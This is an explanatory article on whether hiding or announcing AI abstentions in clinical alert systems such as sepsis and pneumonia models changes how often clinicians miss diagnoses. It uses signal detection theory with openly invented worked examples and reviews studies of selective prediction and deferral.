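# Do Withheld AI Alerts Lead Clinicians to Miss More Diagnoses?

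## What it means to withhold an AI alert

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information about a patient while they decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists several forms of it, including computerized alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, order sets and diagnostic support. Much of the newer software uses machine learning models, which are trained on the records of past patients to estimate how likely a new patient is to have a condition. Because some of these estimates are wrong, some systems show only the ones they rate as reliable and withhold the rest, leaving those decisions to the clinician. Researchers call this design selective prediction. It can protect patients from bad advice, but how well it does so depends on what clinicians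 do when the advice is missing, and in particular on whether they overlook more disease.

### One patient, four conditions

Take an invented patient, a woman of 70 who arrives at a hospital short of breath. She has pneumonia and needs antibiotics. The hospital runs a model that scores the likelihood of pneumonia from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 50 or above. Her score is 58, but it sits close to the threshold and her chest X-ray is blurred, so the software rates the score as unreliable. Her doctor could work under any of four conditions:

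- **No AI.** The doctor examines her, looks at the X-ray and the blood tests, and decides.
- **Output shown.** An alert appears on the screen: pneumonia likely.
- **Silent suppression.** The software drops the alert and nothing appears, exactly as nothing would appear for a patient with a score of 5.
- **Announced abstention.** The software drops the alert and puts a notice in its place. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, an experiment with hospital clinicians, used the words "the model defers to you".

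Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors treat 70 of 100 such patients without AI, 85 when they see the alert, 65 when they see the notice, and 60 when the alert is withheld without a notice. The notice then leads to 20 more missed pneumonias than the alert and 5 more than working without AI, but 5 fewer than withholding the alert without a notice. A claim that withholding "causes more misses" is therefore unclear unless it states the comparison.

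The effect of hiding an output also depends on whether the output was right. If the score of 58 had belonged to a patient without pneumonia, the alert could have led to a needless course of antibiotics, and hiding it would probably have helped.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

An alert turns a graded score into a yes-or-no signal, so someone has to choose the threshold. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER predicts sepsis, the body's dysregulated and often fatal response to infection. It computed a risk score for each patient every hour, and if the score exceeded the threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier tests at that setting,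 only about 20% of alerts were correct. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases.

Those figures describe the software. The errors that reach the patient are the clinician's, and they come in two kinds.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician diagnoses or treats it** | Correct detection | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Clinician does not** | Miss (false negative) | Correct rejection |

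The miss rate is the share of patients with the condition who go undiagnosed or untreated. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without the condition who get the diagnosis or the treatment. A false alert from the software counts as a false alarm only if the clinician acts on it.

Two clinicians can have the same overall accuracy but different error profiles, meaning different balances of misses and false alarms. Imagine 100 patients, 30 of whom have pneumonia. A doctor who treats readily misses 6 of the 30 and gives antibiotics to 14 patients who do not need them. A colleague who treats sparingly misses 12 and overtreats 8. Both make 80 correct decisions, but the first doctor's miss rate is 20% and the second's is 40%. Which profile is worse depends on the disease. Jabbour and colleagues, whose experiment involved acute respiratory failure, point out that undertreating it may do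 more harm than overtreating it.

### Why designers withhold outputs

One reason to withhold alerts is alert fatigue. Clinicians who see many false alerts tire of them and start to distrust the software, which Boussina and colleagues give as a motive for COMPOSER's design. The model compares each new patient's data with examples from its development and labels the case "indeterminate" if the match is too poor. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, using intensive care records from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alerts per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network without this check. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alert an hour instead of about six.

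The other reason is that wrong advice does harm. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output, or the absence of output, more weight than it deserves. Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect on cases where their model was wrong. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's incorrect predictions. The FDA is also concerned that clinicians will over-rely on software recommendations, especially when time is short, according to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary of the agency's position by the law firm AGG.

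Hiding a wrong output removes one source of automation bias but may leave another, because clinicians can also over-rely on the absence of an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient with a lot of missing data may get a low sepsis score, creating "a false sense of confidence", so they want the software to flag such cases. Suppressing an alert without a flag could have much the same effect as the misleading low score.

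### From the reject option to deferral

The idea of a machine that can withhold an answer predates modern AI. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and described how the error rate falls as the system rejects more inputs.

The rule follows from comparing expected penalties. Let a correct output carry a penalty of 0, a wrong output 1 and a withheld output α. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021), a review of uncertainty in medical AI, uses this notation. If the model puts the probability of disease at p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for reporting "present" and p for reporting "absent". Withholding has the lowest expected penalty when both of these exceed α, which happens when p lies between α and 1 − α. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive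 Classification* (2020) uses a penalty of 0.2 as an example. The system then reports "present" above 0.8, reports "absent" below 0.2 and withholds its output in between. The breathless patient's 58, read as a probability of 0.58, falls well inside that range. If α is 0.5 or more, there is no such range, because the more probable output always has an expected penalty of 0.5 or less.

This formula makes two simplifications that cause trouble in a hospital. It penalizes a miss and a false alarm equally, although later versions allow different penalties. It also treats α as a fixed number, when the real loss from withholding is whatever error the clinician goes on to make. A designer who sets α from the error rate of clinicians working without AI assumes that they will decide the same way after an abstention. If the notice or the silence changes their decisions, both α and the band are wrong.

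Chow's rule covers only one reason to abstain, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call ambiguity rejection in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The model cannot separate the classes for cases like this one, perhaps because sick and healthy patients look alike on the data available. The survey distinguishes this from novelty rejection, in which the new case is too unlike anything in the training data for the model's estimate to be reliable. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label is mainly novelty rejection. The distinction matters to whoever receives the case, because an ambiguous patient may need another test, while a case may seem novel only because of a faulty sensor or a missing lab result.

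Current systems handle uncertain cases differently. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a successor to COMPOSER that fires an alert for any score of 0.75 or more. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, and the alert fires only if they support sepsis. On past records, this cut false alerts in a 20-bed unit from about 18 a day to about 4, while the share of sepsis cases caught fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. The nurse sees only whether an alert fires, and can't tell that a borderline score was reviewed. *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, a method that selects patients for immediate action, caps the share of false calls among them, and defers the rest. Whether a sick patient in the deferred group gets treated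 depends on the clinician. MGRI's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* reports on a framework that marks a "Gray Zone" of outputs for human review. In a trial on two FDA-cleared cancer-screening algorithms, the one with the better performance figures was less safe under the strictest requirements.

### A safety feature that may also be a message

Doctors faced with an unusual patient ask a colleague, and Kompa and colleagues argue that software should likewise be able to abstain by answering "I don't know". Their example is two heart-disease patients whose average predicted risks were 55% and 65%. When they refitted the model on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, the predictions had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. A single risk figure would not show that difference, and a doctor who knew of it could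 order more tests for the less certain case. The model could also abstain on patients unlike those in its training data, such as a person with mirrored organs or the patients of a whole hospital.

The argument for having AI defer to humans has gained support. Azad, Krumholz and Saria, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, call such deferral a "first-class safety mechanism" (quoted by Jabbour and colleagues). *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, a 2026 opinion piece on KevinMD, cites a study in which the tool UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of real clinical questions, and treats the refusals as a strength.

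Most of this reasoning supports only telling the clinician about the uncertainty. Kompa and colleagues state explicitly that the software could still display the model's output when the model abstains. Their case does not extend to silent suppression, where the clinician learns neither the output nor the uncertainty. In practice, a system can easily end up suppressing alerts this way. Boussina and colleagues describe an alert for high scores but mention no separate notice for indeterminate cases. Without one, a nurse could not distinguish a low-risk case from one the model could not assess. Even with a notice, the 2021 COMPOSER paper acknowledges, it is not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score.

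A notice creates its own difficulty because clinicians may draw conclusions from it, sometimes correctly. In the 2021 tests, COMPOSER labelled as indeterminate roughly 8% of the time windows from septic patients and 20% of those from non-septic patients. If 50 of every 1,000 windows were septic, the model would label about 4 septic windows and 190 others indeterminate. A nurse who saw the label could then reasonably lower the estimated chance of sepsis from 5% to about 2%.

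German breast screening offers the opposite case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of the software's vendor, followed radiologists using a system that shows only confident outputs. It tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as "normal", triggered a warning for 1.5%, and did neither for the remaining 39% or so. The system gave no notice when it abstained, but the radiologists had learned what the tags meant and could see when one was absent. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" and 1,659 among the 105,848 without that tag, or about 0.13 per 1,000 against 16 per 1,000. A missing "normal" tag was therefore a good reason for more suspicion, although the untagged group includes the examinations that triggered warnings,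 and radiologists may have looked less hard at the tagged ones.

An abstention can be evidence for or against disease, depending on the rule used to withhold alerts, and a clinician who does not know the rule may draw the wrong conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues suspected that some clinicians would take "the model defers to you" to mean that the model had found nothing, and they concluded from their results that deferral is "not necessarily neutral".

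There are therefore several ways to test whether withholding alerts adds misses. If misses rise under announced abstention compared with no AI, the notice itself, or the partial advice around it, has changed how clinicians decide. A similar rise under silent suppression would suggest that they take silence for a negative result. When withholding is compared with showing the outputs, the result depends largely on how many of the hidden outputs were wrong, and in which direction. Researchers also have to count false alarms in each test. More misses with fewer false alarms would suggest that clinicians demand more evidence before they treat, while more misses with no fall in false alarms would suggest that they have become worse at telling sick patients from well ones. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues covers no AI, shown outputs and announced abstention, but not silent suppression, so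 evidence on that condition has to come from other work.

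## What signal detection theory predicts

Clinicians could miss more diagnoses because they demand stronger evidence or because they become worse at telling sick patients from well ones. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each cause. Overall accuracy mixes the two, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Signal Detection Theory* explains. The theory dates from the 1950s, and Green and Swets wrote a standard textbook on it in 1966. It covers any yes-or-no decision based on uncertain evidence. Landy's recent handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, applies it to baggage screeners looking for weapons and radiologists looking for breast cancer.

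Researchers can also use the theory to calculate the error rates of a perfectly rational clinician under each way of withholding an alert. To do this, they need to know how well the clinician distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it, how common the disease is, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Real clinicians may behave differently, but without this baseline it is hard to tell whether a rise in misses is a mistake or a sensible response to the information on the screen.

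### Two curves and a cutoff

Signal detection theory treats a doctor as summing up everything about a patient, from the cough to the blood tests, in one number for the strength of the evidence for pneumonia. Patients with pneumonia get higher numbers on average, but some get lower numbers than some patients without it. In the equal-variance model, the numbers for each group form a bell-shaped normal curve, and the two curves have the same spread and partly overlap.

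The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the doctor's discriminability, or d′ ("d prime"). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the doctor is guessing. The doctor treats every patient whose number exceeds a cutoff, the criterion c. A c of 0 puts the cutoff halfway between the peaks. With a positive c, the doctor requires more evidence and so has more misses and fewer false alarms, while a negative c has the opposite effect.

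Researchers can calculate both quantities from the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, which is the share of sick patients the doctor treats (1 minus the miss rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Landy's example is an observer who says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without one. The z values are 0.78 and −0.39, so d′ is 1.17. On the scale used here, c is −0.20, a slight lean toward "yes".

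Conversely, d′ and c determine the miss and false-alarm rates. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x, the miss rate is Φ(c − d′/2) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−c − d′/2). A doctor with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 misses 23% of sick patients and treats 23% of well ones.

### Where the cutoff should go

The best cutoff depends on how much harm each error does. Let C(miss) and C(false alarm) be the harm of each error compared with the right decision for that patient. The doctor should treat when the odds of disease, given all the evidence, exceed C(false alarm) / C(miss). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the doctor should treat when the odds exceed 1 to 9, a probability above 10%.

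By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the examination multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how many times more common this strength of evidence is among sick patients than among well ones. So the doctor should treat when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (odds against disease) × C(false alarm) / C(miss)

In the equal-variance model, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply d′ times the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Dividing by d′ therefore gives the ideal cutoff:

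c = ln β / d′

The ideal cutoff is higher when a disease is rare and lower when missing it does more harm. Landy notes that radiologists and baggage screeners face both conditions. If one patient in ten is sick and a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the two effects cancel, so β is 1 and the ideal c is 0. Because d′ is in the denominator of the ideal c, a doctor whose own evidence is weak should give more weight to everything else, including the AI.

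### One cutoff for each message

An alert changes the odds of disease, so it should also change the cutoff. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this problem in factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts a human one. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model. In this model, the aid gives its answer first, and the operator then uses a low cutoff after a "yes" and a high one after a "no". According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, this has become the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. The operator's d′ does not change, but β for each cutoff depends on the odds against disease among the cases that get that answer.

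Selective prediction adds a third answer, "uncertain", and then either announces it or hides it among the negatives. Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Its AI sorts them like this:

| AI's internal result | Sick | Well | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident positive (alert) | 60 | 45 | 57.1% |
| Uncertain | 25 | 135 | 15.6% |
| Confident negative | 15 | 720 | 2.0% |

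Under silent suppression, the doctor cannot distinguish the last two groups. Together they contain 40 sick patients out of 895, or 4.5%. If the doctors have a d′ of 1.5 and a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the formula gives these ideal settings:

| What the doctor sees | Probability of disease | Ideal c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in use | 10.0% | 0 | 23% | 23% |
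| Alert | 57.1% | −1.66 | 1% | 82% |
| Silence, with uncertain cases hidden in it | 4.5% | 0.58 | 43% | 9% |
| Notice of abstention | 15.6% | −0.34 | 14% | 34% |
| Silence, when uncertain cases get a notice | 2.0% | 1.12 | 64% | 3% |

The theory predicts that under silent suppression, doctors will miss 43% of the sick patients who get no alert, compared with 23% if there were no AI. They will also overtreat far fewer well patients. Even careful doctors would do this, because a patient without an alert is less likely to be sick, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence before treating.

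Announced abstention has the opposite effect. The uncertain patients are sicker than average, so a doctor who knows the AI has abstained should treat more readily, missing 14% and overtreating 34%. Doctors would miss more diagnoses only if they took the notice as a weak "no" and put the probability of disease below the 10% they started with. A doctor who assumed the same 4.5% risk as when the AI is silent would miss 43% of these patients.

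The picture changes again when the misses are added up over all 1,000 patients:

| Design | Sick patients missed, of 100 | Well patients treated, of 900 | Missed among the 25 uncertain sick patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23 | 204 | 6 |
| Uncertain cases all shown as alerts | 13 | 128 | 1 |
| Silent suppression | 18 | 116 | 11 |
| Announced abstention | 14 | 105 | 3 |
| Silent suppression, doctors unaware of it | 28 | 53 | 16 |

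Compared with no AI, silent suppression lowers total misses from 23 to 18, because doctors act on almost every alert. But it nearly doubles misses among patients whose results the AI withheld. Two researchers studying the same doctors could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one counted every patient and the other counted only the withheld cases.

The last row describes a hospital that used to show an alert for every uncertain case, so its doctors learned that the absence of an alert meant a 2% risk. The hospital then switches on suppression without telling them. They keep their old cutoffs, although the risk without an alert is now 4.5%, and they miss 28 sick patients, more than they would with no AI. This is the most worrying case for silent suppression, and it depends on doctors not knowing that the software has changed.

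Silent suppression also loses information. The AI in this example has a d′ of about 1.9 on its own. If it shared its full graded evidence and the doctors weighted it perfectly, the optimal weighting model that Bartlett and McCarley describe would give a combined d′ of √(1.5² + 1.9²), or about 2.4. The overall error rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.3 under announced abstention and about 2.1 under silent suppression.

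### Why the withholding rule sets the direction

The ideal shift in the cutoff does not depend on prevalence or on the costs of errors. Both affect the doctor's starting point, but the message moves the cutoff by

change in c = −ln(L) / d′

where L is the share of sick patients who get the message divided by the share of well patients who get it. In the example, 25% of sick patients and 15% of well ones are uncertain. L is 1.67, and the cutoff should fall by 0.34. Silent suppression leaves 40% of sick patients and 95% of well ones without an alert, so L is 0.42 and the cutoff should rise by 0.58.

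The same calculation applies to two of the systems described earlier. COMPOSER, the sepsis model, labelled 8% of the time windows from septic patients and 20% of the others as indeterminate. A nurse with a d′ of 1.5 who knew these rates should raise the cutoff by about 0.6 when the label appears. In the German breast screening program, a "normal" tag was missing from about 99% of the examinations in which radiologists found cancer, but from only 40% of the others. A radiologist with the same d′ should lower the cutoff by about 0.6 when the tag is missing, though part of that shift comes from examinations that triggered a warning.

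If researchers choose cases so that sick and well patients are equally likely to get the notice, L is 1 and the ideal cutoff does not move. A higher miss rate in such a study therefore can't be a rational response to the abstention, at least if participants have had a chance to learn what the notice means.

### Telling a stricter cutoff from lost discriminability

Suppose that a group of doctors starts with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, and that their miss rate then rises from 23% to 33%. The false-alarm rate shows why:

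| Change | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stricter cutoff only | 33% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Lower discriminability only | 33% | 33% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Some of each | 33% | 23% | 1.2 | 0.15 |

Researchers often plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Each value of d′ gives one curve on this plot, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A change of criterion moves doctors along their curve, while a loss of discriminability moves them to a lower one. In the final row of the table, misses rise while false alarms stay the same. A change of criterion cannot produce that pattern by itself, although the pattern is easy to mistake for a simple bias toward "no".

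If doctors have only moved their cutoff, the extra misses come with fewer false alarms, and a hospital might be able to move the cutoff back by giving doctors better information about what an abstention means. If discriminability has fallen, the extra misses bring no such benefit to patients.

Bartlett and McCarley point out that a difference in bias after a "yes" and after a "no" from the aid does not prove that people are using two cutoffs, because any strategy of tending to agree with the aid would produce one. In their "coin flip" model, the operator settles every disagreement with the aid at random. Under this model, doctors who treat silence as a "no" examine patients as carefully as before, but they defer to the silence in half the cases they would otherwise have treated. Their hit rate falls from 77% to 39% and their false-alarm rate from 23% to 11%, which gives a d′ of 0.92 and a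 c of 0.75. Measured discriminability falls sharply because the doctors sometimes discard their own judgment, even though they can still tell patients apart as well as before.

Averaging can create the same illusion. If half of a group reads "the model defers to you" as a warning and lowers the cutoff to −0.75, while the other half reads it as reassurance and raises it to 0.75, every doctor still has a d′ of 1.5. But their pooled hit rate is 72% and their pooled false-alarm rate is 28%, which gives a d′ of 1.15 and a c of 0. An analyst using the pooled rates would wrongly conclude that the notice had made doctors less discerning and left their cutoffs unchanged.

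Calculating d′ and c separately for each doctor avoids this problem but needs enough cases per doctor. A doctor who sees only a few sick patients may catch all of them, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Landy describes the usual corrections, one of which adds half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). With very few cases, that correction can noticeably change the results.

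### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that doctors know how common disease is behind each message, but the figures of 4.5% and 15.6% don't appear on the screen. Doctors could learn them from experience, but only if they later find out which patients were sick. Landy reports that even when people know the odds, they typically move the cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. If the doctors made only half the ideal shift, they would miss 32% of sick patients under silence and 18% after a notice, compared with 23% without AI. These effects are still in the predicted direction, but they are much smaller, so a study would need more cases to detect them.

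The assumption that deferred cases are no harder for doctors than other cases is less plausible. The AI may be uncertain because the X-ray is blurred, which also makes it harder for the doctor to read. Suppose that d′ is only 1.0 for such patients. With a neutral cutoff, doctors would miss 31% of the sick ones even if no alerts were withheld. A study that compared misses on deferred cases with misses on other cases would wrongly attribute the effect of the blur to the notice. The right comparison uses the same patients, with and without the notice. After a notice, an ideal doctor with a d′ of 1.0 would miss 16% of the sick patients among the uncertain cases and overtreat 50% of the well ones, so the predicted harm of announced abstention in hard cases is mainly overtreatment.

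The two curves also don't have to be equally wide. Sick patients may vary more than well ones, since illness can range from mild to severe. Landy explains that changing the cutoff then traces a lopsided ROC curve, so the simple formula for d′ gives different answers at different cutoffs. Suppose the spread among sick patients is one and a half times that among well patients, and doctors start with a 23% rate of both misses and false alarms. If they tighten the cutoff until false alarms fall to 9%, the d′ given by the formula rises from 1.5 to 1.7. If they instead relax it until false alarms reach 34%, that d′ falls to 1.4. In both cases, the doctors are no better or worse at telling sick patients from well ones. Researchers can check for this problem by asking doctors for confidence ratings, which provide several points on the curve instead of one.

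The example assumes that the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, so the sick patients the AI fails to flag are no harder for the doctor to diagnose than the ones it catches. This may be the weakest assumption. It could be roughly true if the AI works from years of records and the doctor from the bedside, but it is probably false if both are reading the same X-ray. In the extreme case, where the AI uses only information the doctor has already taken into account, its silence adds no information and the ideal cutoff does not move. A rational doctor would then make the same decisions as without AI, and any additional misses when the AI is silent would be errors of reasoning.

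### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists call this error correlation neglect. People treat two sources that share evidence as independent, so they count the shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the well. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the second flag rested entirely on the same evidence as the first, the probability would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who believed it was 83.1% would badly overtreat.

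The same mistake can produce misses when the AI gives no alert. Doctors at the hospital in the earlier example should treat above a 10% probability. An examination puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 15%, and no alert appears. If the missing alert is independent evidence, it lowers the chance to 7%, and the doctor is right not to treat. If the AI used only the X-ray that the doctor had already considered, the chance is still 15%. A doctor who still lowers the estimate to 7% will wrongly leave the patient untreated.

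Amin and colleagues measure the problem with an overlap coefficient, λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. They define the benefit of AI assistance as the value of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly. Someone who completely ignores the overlap gains from even a weak AI if λ is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse because it adds too little new evidence to make up for the double counting.

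Their model concerns estimates of a quantity. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to yes-or-no decisions and adds a trust parameter, the weight a person gives the AI relative to the weight Bayes' rule would give it. For people who ignore the overlap, a weak AI does harm when λ exceeds 1 minus half the trust parameter. At full trust, the AI helps only if its capability is more than 2λ − 1 times the human's. Capability in this model is half the square of d′, so if a doctor has a d′ of 1.5 and λ is 0.9, the AI needs a d′ above 1.34 to help.

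This model predicts little harm, though. If half the patients are sick, the doctor alone would be right 77.3% of the time. At a λ of 0.9 and full trust, the worst possible AI lowers that to 76.4%, and complete overlap lowers it to 76.0%. Correlation neglect could matter more for particular patients, like the one with a 15% chance of pneumonia, but it is unlikely to lower overall accuracy much by itself.

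The evidence that people ignore overlap completely is also weak. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data in which online workers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an older AI model, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI only about 28% of the ideal weight, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. With trust that low, λ would have to exceed about 0.86 before a weak AI did any harm. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b. A radiologist and an AI that read the same image may overlap far more, and Kong and colleagues caution that their estimates may not carry over to medicine.

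### When withholding is more than an absence

Kong and colleagues recommend withholding an AI's advice when the AI is too weak to help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes the same choice differently, by applying signal detection theory to the advice itself. The "signal" is a correct recommendation, which the person has to tell from an incorrect one. In this framework, people can do badly because they take too little advice or because they cannot tell good advice from bad.

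If p is the human's accuracy alone and q is the AI's, its formula for accuracy with advice is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

H is the share of correct advice that people accept when they would otherwise have been wrong, and F is the share of incorrect advice that they accept when they would otherwise have been right. Subtracting p, their accuracy without advice, shows that advice helps only if (1 − p)qH is greater than p(1 − q)F. Suppose doctors are right 77% of the time (p = 0.77) and the AI is right on 60% of its uncertain cases (q = 0.6). Showing those outputs would improve accuracy only if doctors accepted correct advice at least 2.2 times as often as incorrect advice. Many people might struggle to do that, which is a reasonable argument for hiding the outputs.

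But the subtraction assumes that doctors without the advice are right as often as they would be with no AI, just as Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for rejecting a case. The recommendation from Kong and colleagues relies on the same assumption about doctors. That assumption is reasonable if a hospital removes an AI altogether, but much less safe when the AI withholds outputs case by case, because doctors see alerts for other patients and can draw conclusions from the lack of one. In the 1,000-patient example, that inference raises the miss rate from 23% to 43%.

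Doctors may also change how carefully they look after seeing the AI's output. The contingent criterion model gives each doctor a fixed d′, but in practice a doctor can order another test or reread the notes. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model people who choose how much effort to put into gathering information after receiving AI advice. They prove that if there are only two possible states, such as sick and well, the advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions, even if that person then gathers less information.

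With three possible states, AI advice can leave the patient worse off. Chen and colleagues describe a patient who may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or a third condition in which treatment is harmful. The AI's advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have helped the patient more than the advice did. A breathless patient can have many conditions besides pneumonia, so a guarantee that holds for two states may be of limited use in an emergency department.

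That guarantee also covers only the average quality of decisions. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use a similar model of limited attention and find that machine input always improves overall accuracy but can make one type of error more common, in their example false positives. A small change to the hospital example shows how misses could increase instead. If doctors look less closely when no alert appears, and their d′ for those patients falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the ideal cutoff rises as well. The miss rate for those patients goes from 43% to 55% while the false-alarm rate stays at 9%, so a hospital that audited only unnecessary treatment would not detect the increase in misses.

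## Simulations of selective prediction and what they assume

In theory, withholding an output can raise or lower a clinician's miss rate, but much of the evidence in favor of withholding comes from simulations. Researchers take decisions that clinicians made without AI and calculate what would have happened if a selective system had been in use, so no clinician in these studies ever faced a withheld output.

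### How the calculation works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Doctors judge a set of past cases without AI, or researchers take the doctors' decisions from medical records.
2. The AI processes the same cases.
3. The researchers choose a withholding rule, such as a minimum level of confidence.
4. Where the AI would give an output, they count either the AI's own decision or the decision of a doctor who has seen it.
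5. Where the AI would abstain, they insert the doctor's decision from step 1.

They then compare all the decisions with the correct diagnoses. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, write the version in which the AI decides alone as a formula:

joint error rate = (AI's errors on the cases it keeps + doctors' errors on the cases it refers) / all cases

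They applied it to ultrasound scans of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients, using about 14 doctors' opinions per examination. The combined system outperformed both the doctors and the AI, but its performance fell again if it referred too many cases. The best number to refer depends on the doctors' error rate, which the formula takes from their existing readings.

This method usefully accounts for withheld cases being harder than average, because it uses doctors' decisions on those same cases. But step 5 rules out any effect of the abstention itself, because every simulated decision on a withheld case is a copy of the solo decision. The miss rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c for those cases therefore stay the same as they were without AI, no matter how much data the simulation uses.

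For the uncertain patients in the 1,000-patient hospital described earlier, a simulation would give 6 misses and 31 false alarms, whether or not the doctors got a notice. Signal detection theory predicts 11 misses and 12 false alarms under silent suppression, and 3 misses and 46 false alarms with a notice.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) traces this assumption to two 2023 simulations, one by Farzaneh's team and one by Wang's. This is an earlier version of the team's paper on hospital clinicians. Its experiment tested the assumption directly and found that clinicians missed more diagnoses after a notice that the AI had withheld its prediction than they did without AI.

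Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, used 414 chest X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The AI decided alone unless its score fell in the middle of the scale, which happened for 20.8% of the X-rays. Using the doctors' readings for those X-rays gave an overall accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 80.8% for doctors alone and 84.7% for the AI alone. The simulated miss rate was 20%, down from 27% for doctors alone. On the X-rays with middle scores, the doctors were right 69.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the AI. Farzaneh and colleagues describe the study as retrospective and hypothetical.

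In the study by Wang's team, clinicians made every decision and read the same knee scans with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a third round by combining those readings, using the assisted ones where the AI tended to help and the unassisted ones where it tended to mislead.

Even recent work with real readings relies on the same substitution. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, report that researchers in their field normally simulate the human readings too. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. For each possible finding, their system lets the AI decide, defers to a radiologist, or defers and shows the radiologist the AI's output. It was 97.5% accurate, compared with 92.3% for radiologists who always had the AI's help. Different radiologists had read different images, so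 the team pooled their answers into one composite reader. The study therefore can't show how a radiologist would react when the system offers help on one finding and none on the next.

### A simulated clinician who only escalates

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied silent suppression on a much larger scale, using hundreds of thousands of emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. They tried three auditors, separate programs that hid predictions flagged as likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

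The team took the clinicians' own decisions from the records, namely the urgency score at triage and whether they sent the patient home. To estimate how clinicians would respond to the AI, the team wrote two rules. The simulated clinician accepted only predictions that the patient was worse off than the record suggested. It always accepted those predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted them 20% of the time for everyone else. If the auditor hid the prediction, the simulation kept the recorded decision.

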